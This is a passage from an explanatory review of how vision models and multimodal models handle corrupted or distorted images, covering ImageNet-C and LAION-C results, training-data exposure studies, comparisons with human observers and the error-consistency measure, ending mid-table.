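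Network design also matters. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared a ViT-L with BiT, an enlarged ResNet, after pre-training on the same 14 million ImageNet photographs. Their clean accuracies were close, at 85.2% and 84.7%, but the transformer had an mCE of 45.5, compared with 58.3 for BiT. At severity 5, the transformers did better on every corruption except contrast. The two families also differed in training procedure, so design may not account for the whole gap.

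Paul and Chen's ViT-L trained on about eleven times as many photographs as the ordinary ViT-L in the table above, but did slightly worse. Differences in the training recipes probably outweighed the extra data.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3

Meta trained DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of vision transformers, on photographs without labels or captions. A student network receives several crops of a picture and learns to match the output of a teacher network, which receives only the larger crops. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, as in CoTTA. To classify ImageNet photographs, researchers freeze the trained network and train a single linear layer on its features, a test called a linear probe.

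*DINOv2* (2023) reports results for four sizes of network, all trained on 142 million photographs. As size increased, mCE fell from 54.4 to 42.7, 31.5 and 28.2, while clean accuracy rose from 81.1% to 86.5%. The largest network was only 0.2 points more accurate on clean images than the second largest, but its mCE was 3.3 points lower.

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a network with 7 billion weights that was trained on about 1.7 billion photographs and reached an mCE of 19.6. The next table compares it with earlier models.

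| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | mCE | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 76.1% | 76.7 | Fully trained, 224 pixels |
| BiT (ResNet-101, three times wider) | 14 million | 84.7% | 58.3 | Fine-tuned |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 85.2% | 45.5 | Fine-tuned |
| ResNeXt-101 | 3.5 billion | 85.4% | 45.7 | Fine-tuned, 224 pixels |
| Noisy Student | 81 million, plus ImageNet | 88.4% | 28.3 | Fully trained, 299 pixels |
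| Masked ViT-H | 1.3 million | 76.6% | 61.4 | Frozen, 224 pixels |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G | 2 billion | 86.2% | 45.3 | Frozen, 224 pixels |
| DINOv2, largest | 142 million | 86.5% | 28.2 | Frozen, 224 pixels |
| DINOv2, largest | 142 million | 87.3% | 24.1 | Frozen, 448 pixels |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion | 88.4% | 19.6 | Frozen, 512 pixels |

The test conditions can change a score as much as a new model can. DINOv2's mCE improved from 28.2 to 24.1 when the DINOv3 team tested it on larger inputs, so about half of the apparent progress from DINOv2's 28.2 to DINOv3's 19.6 comes from the larger inputs. Larger inputs don't always help, and the masked ViT-H's mCE worsened from 33.8 to 36.8 at 448 pixels. Freezing that network and training only a linear probe, instead of fine-tuning it, raised its mCE much more, from 33.8 to 61.4.

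### How much of this is due to the number of images?

The number of training images predicts mCE poorly, even among models tested in the same way. OpenCLIP, an open copy of the image-text model CLIP, was trained on 2 billion captioned images. DINOv2 was trained on a fourteenth as many and had almost the same clean accuracy, but its mCE was 17 points better. Another self-supervised model, iBOT, was trained on only 14 million images and had an mCE of 43.9, slightly better than OpenCLIP's.

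Network size doesn't predict the scores well either. In the 2025 tests, EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion weights, had an mCE of 33.0, and Web-DINO, which is as large as DINOv3, had 31.2. Both did worse than the much smaller DINOv2.

A network can also acquire this robustness without training on the large collection. In *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024), student networks learned to copy DINOv2 using only ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. The ViT-L student had an mCE of 29.9, against 31.4 for the DINOv2 model of the same size, with nearly equal clean accuracy. The smaller students also beat their DINOv2 counterparts. The large collection may still be necessary, since the teachers had trained on 142 million photographs, but ordinary clean photographs were enough to pass on the robust features they had learned.

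### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

DINOv3's 19.6 appears to be the lowest published mCE for a network that doesn't adapt during the test. Multiplying it by AlexNet's average error gives an estimated error rate of 15% or 16% on the corrupted pictures, only about four points higher than on the clean ones. PEcore, a model trained on captioned pictures, came second in the same comparison with 22.7. SigLIP 2, also trained on captioned pictures, had an mCE of 30.0, even though its clean accuracy of 89.1% was higher than DINOv3's.

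Models adapted to the test images had scored almost this low several years earlier. An archived leaderboard, *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C*, lists a 2021 EfficientNet-L2 with an mCE of 22 after self-training on the unlabelled test images. A companion leaderboard, *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, lists a 2022 ViT-H trained only on ImageNet, with an mCE of 31.4.

Many widely used models fall far short of these scores. Without adaptation, CLIP's accuracy is low and varies greatly between corruptions. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives 55.0% on brightness but only 13.0% on Gaussian noise. These figures probably come from severity 5, so they shouldn't be compared with an mCE over all five severities.

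*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on images altered by nine kinds of ordinary edit, such as JPEG compression and changes of contrast. It found the models "generally non-robust". Its measures track how far an edit moves a model's features, which can shift without changing the predicted class. However, the paper also found that the edits lowered classification accuracy.

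Li and colleagues report that recent models' scores have levelled off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes well between them.

### Seventeen tests on people and machines

To compare such models with people, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, assembled 17 datasets. None of them is ImageNet-C. Twelve contain the distortions from the Tübingen group's 2018 study, including noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and eidolons. The other five are:

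- sketches
- edge drawings
- silhouettes
- photographs repainted in the style of paintings
- cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture belong to different classes

The human data consist of 85,120 trials by 90 observers. The researchers collected new data for the twelve distortions because different people had seen different pictures in the 2018 study, so their responses could not be compared on single images. They reused earlier data for the edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. Four observers viewed each of the twelve distortions, and between five and ten viewed each of the other five datasets.

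Participants did the 16-category task in a darkened laboratory, where each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds and was followed by a mask. They first completed 320 practice trials on undistorted pictures and could earn a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy. People and networks received pictures of the same size, 224 by 224 pixels.

The averages leave out the easiest level of each distortion, because those images are hardly distorted. They also leave out levels at which people were less than 20% accurate, including the two lowest contrasts. Leaving out these harder levels probably favours people slightly, since VGG-16 was more accurate than people at the lowest contrast in 2017.

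The 52 models were 24 standard convolutional networks, eight self-supervised networks, five adversarially trained networks, five vision transformers, six BiT models, two SWSL models, one Noisy Student model and one CLIP model. The SWSL models were trained on 940 million loosely labelled web images. The table shows a selection of the models, with accuracy averaged over the 17 datasets.

| Model | Training images | Average accuracy |
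|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million before filtering | 82.9% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 70.6% |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% |
| SimCLR ResNet-50, four times wider | 1.3 million | 67.7% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 14 million | 65.4% |
| DenseNet-201, best standard network | 1.3 million | 62.1% |
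| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1% |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% |

Noisy Student beat the human average by a wide margin. The ViT-L trained on 14 million images also exceeded it, and CLIP came close. But the models still tended to make mistakes on different images than people did.

### Data size and architecture

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that larger training sets had the biggest effect on accuracy. They fitted a regression to the 52 models using architecture, training objective, and whether each model had trained on more data than standard ImageNet. Training on more data was strongly associated with higher accuracy (p < 0.00000001). A larger training set shows each kind of object in more settings and in pictures of more varied quality, so a network is less able to rely on patterns specific to one dataset.

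The three ResNet-50s in the table suggest that the benefit of more training images shrinks quickly. Going from 1.3 million to 14 million images came with a gain of 9.5 points, but going from there to 940 million, 67 times as many, added only 2.3. The comparison isn't exact, because BiT's version of the network has different normalisation layers. The regression couldn't detect this pattern because it classed both 14 million and 940 million as "large". Noisy Student beat both SWSL networks by at least 13 points with a smaller pool of images, so its method and its much larger network must have contributed a good deal.

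Transformers helped, but how much is less clear. Geirhos and colleagues say that the effects of architecture and data appear additive, and that transformers trained only on ImageNet already beat standard convolutional networks. ViT-L (70.6%) and ViT-B (65.8%) did, but ViT-S, the smallest, scored 57.9%, below several standard networks. In the regression for accuracy, being a transformer had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.86), though it did change the effect of data size (p = 0.017). These results support an advantage for large transformers more than for transformers in general.

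### Self-supervised and adversarially trained networks

The eight self-supervised models were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without labels. They used contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one picture and different features to different pictures. Most did no better than ordinary networks. The exceptions were three versions of SimCLR, which did well on uniform noise, low contrast and pictures with only fine detail.

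SimCLR's training includes strong colour changes and blur. Geirhos and colleagues compared it with networks trained on labels using the same alterations, and those networks did just as well. The benefit came from the alterations, and training without labels added nothing.

DINOv2's later success doesn't contradict this, because the eight models of 2021 were convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, while DINOv2 combined self-supervision with transformers and 142 million images.

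Adversarial training didn't close the gap either. The five networks, again ResNet-50s, differed only in the strength of the attacks they had trained against. Average accuracy was 54.5% for the network trained without attacks, 55.1% for the one trained against the weakest and 50.1% for the one trained against the strongest. These networks lost about half of their accuracy when a picture was rotated by 90 degrees. Adversarial training protects against tiny changes to the pixels, whereas the distortions in this study are large. The training also made the networks rely much more on shape, which is further evidence that shape bias alone doesn't produce robustness.

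### Where people stayed ahead

The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 datasets. The 12 include uniform noise, rotation, the three kinds of eidolon and pictures with only fine detail, and people had been far ahead on all of these in 2018.

People remained more robust on five datasets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and low-pass filtered (blurred) pictures. The first three contain little or none of an object's normal texture. On cue-conflict images, the shape counts as the correct answer and a network that correctly identifies the texture is marked wrong, so the human lead there is partly a difference in preference.

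Blur matters most for ImageNet-C, because four of its 15 corruptions are kinds of blur. Blur also produced the largest gaps in Shen and colleagues' later tests. The 2021 study's 17 datasets include nothing like ImageNet-C's snow, frost, fog or JPEG compression, so its results don't show whether models match people on those.

### Why did CLIP do well?

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with captions from the internet. It has one network for images and another for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption similar, and those for mismatched pairs different. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $u_i$ for picture $i$ and $v_i$ for its caption, the loss for matching pictures to captions is

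$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from poor ones. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all $N$. A second term does the same with pictures and captions exchanged. In classification, short texts such as "a photo of a dog" take the place of the captions.

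CLIP was close to people on every measure in the 2021 study, including agreement on individual pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested three possible reasons.

Noisy Student used a pool of 300 million images, similar in size to CLIP's, and was more accurate than CLIP, but the images it got wrong overlapped much less with the ones people got wrong. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the quantity of data probably wasn't what made CLIP's errors more human-like. Quantity may still have raised CLIP's accuracy.

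About 6% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong, so CLIP may have benefited from not learning from them. The researchers had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet, then trained one ResNet-50 on its first choices and another on its full probabilities. Neither was more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. But they matched ImageNet's original labels on only 63.5% and 64.6% of the validation pictures, compared with about 76% for the ordinary network. CLIP's labels may therefore have contained more mistakes than the ones they replaced, which makes this a weak test of better labels. The test also used ImageNet's photographs and list of classes, so it didn't measure what captions add.

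OpenAI also trained a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer. It did poorly on nearly all the datasets, except on pictures containing only fine detail. So neither the image-text loss nor a large set of captioned pictures is enough on its own. Geirhos and colleagues inferred that the loss and the transformer work well only in combination. To confirm this, researchers would need a transformer trained on the same 400 million pictures with an ordinary loss, which the study didn't include.

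### Limits of the human comparison

On most of these distortions, the best models do as well as people who see the image only briefly. Geirhos and colleagues note that people might do better with more time, so the study doesn't show whether the models match people who can look for longer.

The regression also does not cleanly isolate the effect of training set size, because the training sets differed in content as well as size. BiT was trained on 14 million labelled ImageNet pictures, SWSL on loosely labelled web images, Noisy Student on photographs labelled by another network, and CLIP on images with captions. A controlled test would be to train the same network on random samples of different sizes from a single collection.

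Web data also complicates the comparison, because a distortion missing from an ImageNet network's training data may be present in images collected from the internet. Geirhos and colleagues warned that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is blurry for models trained on such data. They thought CLIP probably hadn't been trained on eidolons or cue-conflict images, but had probably been trained on more greyscale and low-contrast images than the ImageNet networks had.

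## Are web-trained models robust, or have they seen the corruptions before?

Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2021 that models trained on web data may already have been trained on the distortions used to test them. Li and colleagues used this concern to criticize ImageNet-C itself. People upload many grainy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed photographs, so a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures has probably learned from many of them. ImageNet-C was meant to measure accuracy on unfamiliar distortions, and it may no longer do so for such a model.

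As a check, Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage.

Knowing whether a model saw similar corruptions in training helps predict how well it will handle corruptions that nobody thought to test. Someone who only needs a model that works in fog has little reason to care whether it learned about fog from web images.

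Finding corrupted pictures in the training set doesn't prove that they cause the high scores. Mintun and colleagues' experiments make a causal link plausible, because their networks learned to handle a corruption even when very few training pictures had it. But exposure alone clearly doesn't explain the scores, since DINOv2 had a much better mCE than OpenCLIP after training on far fewer web pictures. ImageNet also differs from the larger web datasets only in degree, since its photographs came from the web too and some had been through filters.

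### Removing pictures that resemble the test

The most direct way to test the exposure argument is to remove the suspect pictures and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for changes of style in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* CLIP is far more accurate than ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of the ImageNet classes) and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions). LAION-400M contains near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-copies of 0.04% of them.

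The researchers started from a version of LAION with about 200 million pictures, from which they had removed duplicates, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They measured the similarity of two pictures by the angle between their CLIP features $u_x$ and $u_t$:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{u_x\cdot u_t}{\|u_x\|\,\|u_t\|}$$

For each test picture $t$, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION picture $x$ that was more similar still:

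$$\text{remove } x \text{ if } s(x,t)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(z,t)$$

For example, if the ImageNet picture closest to a drawing of a violin had a similarity of 0.6 to it, every LAION picture with a higher similarity to the drawing was removed. The cleaned collection was then no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million pictures, and a CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% instead of 50.2%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same clean accuracy would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP kept an advantage of roughly 30 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches to the test pictures explain only a small part of CLIP's success.

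### Removing a whole style

The cleaned collections still contained millions of drawings. A model trained without the closest matches to a sketch of a dog can still learn how drawings differ from photographs from sketches of cats and chairs.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the style itself. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then trained classifiers to label the rest. The classifiers accepted a picture only above a confidence level at which they had been right 98% of the time on held-out pictures. This produced 57 million natural pictures. By the same standard, the 2023 study's most thoroughly cleaned collection still had about 11 million renditions.

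The group trained the same CLIP design from scratch on several collections of 57 million pictures. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over several test sets of each type. The group had also removed pictures of the wrong type from these test sets.

| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
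| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on natural pictures. The relative loss hardly changed when the researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million pictures, so adding photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Removing near-copies of the test pictures from the training data has little effect, because a model can still learn a style from other pictures that have it. Removing all pictures in that style takes away most of the benefit of web training. If corruptions work the same way, training on foggy pictures of other things would be enough for a model to recognise a tow truck in a foggy picture.

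### Why noise and blur may be different

Neither study tested models on ImageNet-C, and the 57 million "natural" training pictures still included many with noise or blur. The 2024 study's labelling rules count a blurry, grainy or low-resolution photograph as natural if its texture survives. The rules put pictures that had lost much of their texture into the other two groups, so the filter removed some of the most damaged ones.

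A drawing also differs more from a clean photograph than a slightly noisy photograph does. It may lack shading, colour and texture, which leaves a model trained only on photographs with less to go on. Removing noisy pictures from the training data could therefore reduce performance less than removing drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other kinds of change, but they admit that some are hard to define well enough to filter.

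Corrupted images are hard to filter out of a web collection. Almost every picture on the web has been compressed to some degree, and blur ranges from invisible to total, so any filter would need an arbitrary cut-off. Until someone trains a model on a web collection without noise, blur or fog, the evidence that exposure during training explains ImageNet-C scores will be indirect.

### Six artificial distortions

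Li and colleagues built a new benchmark, LAION-C, rather than changing the training data. They designed its six distortions to be rare even on the web.

| Distortion | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and moves the colour channels out of line |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, roughly vertical strokes |
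| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures |
| Stickers | Pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over the picture |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid |

The benchmark has 131,040 pictures, made by applying all six distortions at five levels to each of 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs. The photographs belong to 16 broad categories, though not the same ones as in the Tübingen group's earlier task. They include fruit, snakes and musical instruments, for example, but not airplanes or ovens. The researchers checked the photographs by hand and removed any that showed objects from two categories.

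The LAION-C paper offers three kinds of evidence that its corruptions are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's are. One is the search described above, which found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. This shows that the old corruptions are common, but not that the new ones are rare. "Glitch" effects and mosaics made of small photographs are both popular on the web, and the program for Glitched drew on a publicly available tool for making glitch pictures.

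LAION-C is also harder for recent models. Their scores on it are lower and more widely spread than on ImageNet-C, where they have levelled off. But difficulty is weak evidence that the corruptions are unfamiliar, because a picture that is almost entirely covered is hard to recognise even for a model that has trained on thousands like it.

The remaining evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares two collections through the features that a network computes from them. If the features have means $m_A$ and $m_B$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$, then

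$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m_A-m_B\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B-2(\Sigma_A\Sigma_B)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term compares the average features, and the second compares how the features vary. With features from a CLIP model, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This is the best evidence of the three because it measures both benchmarks against LAION directly. But it compares whole collections, and a few hundred thousand glitched pictures among 400 million would barely change LAION's average. Mintun and colleagues' results suggest that this many might still be enough for a model to learn from. Together, the evidence supports the claim that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C, but not that its distortions are entirely new to the models.

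### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students took the test in a darkened cabin. The researchers excluded a twentieth, who reported extreme tiredness. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the earlier Tübingen experiments. The student then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials, and could earn a small bonus for doing well.

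Li and colleagues tested 58 models. The best was EVA-G, a very large vision transformer whose pre-training involved filling in hidden parts of about 30 million pictures. The next table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the five levels. The best-model column shows the highest score on each distortion among the 18 models in the paper's main results.

| Distortion | EVA-G | Best model | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
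|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 55.3 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 97.2 | 98.6 | 53.1 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 67.5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

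EVA-G beat the average person by about 20 points overall, but nearly all of that lead came from three of the six distortions. On those three, EVA-G averaged 77.2% and people 38.8%. On the other three, Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, EVA-G averaged 57.7% and people 55.1%.

Many of the distorted pictures are so hard to classify that they might not contain enough information. To rule this out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned another large transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the LAION-C distortions applied.

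| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

After fine-tuning, average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the pictures are solvable in principle. The gains on Geometric Shapes and Stickers are uncertain, because the paper's level-by-level results imply quite different starting accuracies for those two. Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned network relies on cues that people wouldn't use, so the test doesn't show that a person could learn to solve the same pictures.

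### Have machines overtaken people?

Li and colleagues describe their results as a "paradigm shift" in which the best models match or outperform the best human observers. Only four of the 18 models in the main results scored above the "best person" average of 55.2%, though nine scored above the average person. A ViT-B trained on 2 billion LAION images scored only 36.4%.

The 55.2% figure combines the best students' scores on different distortions, because each student saw only two of the six. The matching figure for models is 70.5%, about 15 points higher.

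The students' scores are also less precise than the models'. Each student classified 300 pictures with a given distortion, so the best student's 58.0% on Mosaic has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 64%, which includes the best model's 53.6%. The 58.0% may also be partly luck, since it is the highest of only about six students' scores. The best student scores slightly higher than the best model on Mosaic, but the average student scores about three points lower than that model. On Glitched, the best student and the best model are effectively tied.

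Models have a much larger lead on Stickers and Geometric Shapes, but this may not reflect better recognition of objects. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the first level and 92% at the last, and the shapes cover 62% to 93%. When a fish is almost completely covered, open water at the edge of the picture is still a good clue. Li and colleagues think the models probably use such background clues. The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, and the classifiers, unlike the students, had all trained on ImageNet at some stage, so they had learned which backgrounds go with which objects in this kind of photograph. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the objects on misleading backgrounds before adding the stickers.

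Pre-training may have helped too. EVA-G learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this training makes models better at handling covered objects. If so, a distortion that is rare on the web can still resemble something in the training procedure. The results for BEiT-v2, a transformer with similar pre-training, only partly support their suggestion. Its large version scored 43.8% on Stickers, well above most of the other models, but just 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

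EVA-G beat the average person by 44 points on Luminance Checkerboard. Background clues can't explain this result, because the corruption doesn't cover the object. As with low contrast, a network can use small differences within a very dark or very bright cell that a person may not be able to see beside a glaring one. This gives the network a real advantage in recognising the object, though partly because it reads pixel values directly from the image file.

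The size of the overall gap also depends on how the researchers set the difficulty. They tuned the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a ViT-B did no better than chance. Suppose people fail at level 5 of some distortion and a strong model still gets 60%. Adding harder levels would increase the model's average lead, and replacing the hard levels with mild ones would shrink it. The 20-point difference between EVA-G and the average person is therefore specific to the levels used.

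Li and colleagues found in early trials that current models coped well with simpler distortions, so they chose ones that gave models trouble. This makes the models' success on the final set more impressive. The results support the claim that the best classifiers now equal people on several strange distortions, and that the large lead people once had is gone. They give much less support to a general claim of superhuman robustness, since the models' biggest leads are on covered objects and on a manipulation of brightness that suits machines.

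### Why Shen and colleagues found a gap

Shen and colleagues also published their final results in 2025, and found that no network matched people over the full range of noise and blur. The LAION-C students had 2.5 seconds per picture and worked in a laboratory, while Shen and colleagues' participants had only a brief glimpse and used their own computers. Both differences should have helped the students, so they can't explain why people did better relative to machines in the online study.

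The choice of models partly explains why Shen and colleagues reported a human lead and Li and colleagues did not. Many of Shen and colleagues' networks were ResNet-50s trained in different ways. They included DINOv2-giant, but their only CLIP model was a ViT-B/32, and they tested no EVA model. On LAION-C, the ViT-B with the same patch size trailed the average person by more than ten points. If Li and colleagues had tested only models of that strength, they would probably have reported a human lead too.

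People also have a lifetime of experience with blur, dim light and frosted glass, but few have practised recognising objects through a thousand coloured shapes. Exposure may therefore help people on familiar corruptions as much as it helps models.

The scoring also leads to different conclusions. Li and colleagues average over all levels, so a model's gain at one level can offset a loss at another, which Shen and colleagues' human-relative index doesn't allow. Even in LAION-C, the best student beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. The two studies don't directly conflict, because they didn't give the same models the same pictures. Running EVA-G on Shen and colleagues' images, for which the human answers are public, would be an easy way to measure how much of the gap is left.

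### Models that answer questions about pictures

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are multimodal models, which take pictures and text as input and reply in text. Li and colleagues gave them the 16 category names, with examples of each, and asked them to name the main object in each of 48,000 LAION-C pictures. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% accuracy and Gemini 50.2%. Like the classifiers, GPT-4o did better than the average person on checkerboards and shapes and did worse on mosaics. When it misidentified a picture with stickers, it had usually described what was on the stickers. Both models date from 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them.

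Later tests mostly use questions instead of categories, which creates a new difficulty. A model can often guess the answer without looking. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, therefore also asked each question with the picture removed. They define relative corruption error as the share of the picture's benefit that a corruption destroys:

$$\text{RCE}=\frac{\text{accuracy on clean pictures}-\text{accuracy on corrupted pictures}}{\text{accuracy on clean pictures}-\text{accuracy without pictures}}\times100\%$$

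Molmo2-8B correctly answered 88.4% of the questions in MMBench, a general test, with clean pictures and 40.0% without any pictures. The most harmful setting lowered its score by 33.9 points, or 70% of the benefit of having the picture. This percentage is a different measure from ImageNet-C's relative corruption error.

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 openly available models on 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. Nine of the models make up the main comparison. Most mild alterations cost these models at most one point on MMBench, but a few caused much larger losses:

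- Mild frosted glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a severe loss of brightness cost only 1.6.
- Elastic distortion and a resampling operation were among the most harmful changes, with losses of up to 34 points.
- Turning the picture upside down did more damage than 39 of the 42 corruptions at full strength.
- Inverting the colours cost 10.1 points.

The last two results may overstate the weakness, because changing the picture can change the correct answer to a question such as what colour a car is or what stands above a table.

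The models did well on images with noise and JPEG compression, which are among the most common kinds of damage online, and badly on images with finely displaced detail, which is rarer. We would expect this pattern if the models' robustness came from seeing the corruptions in training. Saxena and colleagues instead attribute the poor results to a general weakness with spatial changes, possibly caused by the way the models split images into patches. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't control what the models were trained on.

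On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from university subjects, the models scored only 31% to 42% even with clean pictures. One small model had a negative average relative corruption error, meaning it did slightly better with corrupted pictures than with clean ones. Clean pictures had raised its accuracy by only 7.1 points, so there was little gain for corruption to remove. A multimodal model can therefore seem robust on a test because it hardly uses the pictures.

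The choice of pictures has a similar effect. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), blur lowered small models' scores by zero to four points, but the test had only 100 pictures, and two of the models had already answered correctly on all of them. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) found much larger effects when models wrote captions for photographs of products. Blur lowered the odds of success by 93.8% for the best model, a GPT model. If it had described 95% of the good photographs correctly, for instance, its success rate on blurred ones would have dropped to about 54%. Identifying a product often depends on reading small print, which blur makes illegible long before it hides the shape of the packet.

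*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tests whether models, including the newest ones, can predict how much accuracy they will lose on degraded pictures. In the blur test, most of the 25 open models underestimated their accuracy, often predicting zero even though guessing alone would have scored above zero. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their losses much more accurately than the open models did, but no more accurately than the study's reference prediction. Accurate predictions help people decide when to trust a model's answer about a bad photograph, but a model that predicts its losses accurately can still lose a lot of accuracy.

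## Do machines that match human accuracy make human errors?

Two observers who are each 80% accurate on the same 100 pictures may misclassify the same 20 or entirely different ones. If they misclassify the same pictures, they are more likely to be recognising objects in a similar way. Researchers therefore compare answers picture by picture to find out whether networks as accurate as people also recognise objects as people do.

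### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often two observers are both right or both wrong isn't enough. Two observers with 95% accuracy agree in this sense on at least 90% of pictures, even if they never fail on the same one. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore proposed error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. If two observers have accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on a share

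$$p_{\text{exp}}=p_A\,p_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

of the pictures. If they actually agree on a share $p_{\text{obs}}$, their error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Error consistency is 1 when both observers fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose one observer is right on 90 pictures out of 100 and another on 80. Chance agreement is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. If they agree on 80 pictures, their error consistency is $(0.80-0.74)/(1-0.74)\approx0.23$. Both are then wrong on five of the same pictures, compared with two expected by chance.

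The formula also counts pictures that both observers get right, so its name is slightly misleading. *Beyond accuracy* defends the name by arguing that people and networks are both usually right, so their few errors are the most informative part of the data.

Error consistency can't reach 1 when two observers differ in accuracy. In the example, the observer with 90% accuracy makes only ten errors, so the two observers can share at most ten, and $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.62. With accuracies of 90% and 30%, the limit is 0.09. If a classifier made no mistakes, its error consistency with any person who made some would be exactly 0.

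### Networks agree with networks

In their 2021 comparison of people with 52 models, Geirhos and colleagues found that most networks failed on the same sketches, whatever their design or training method. People also agreed well with one another, but less well with the networks. The division was less clear for some models with large training sets, especially CLIP and the SWSL models. A few models agreed with people more than with ordinary networks, which the researchers had not seen before.

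To investigate why networks agree, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four other networks. The table gives error consistency.

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Repainted photographs | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict images |
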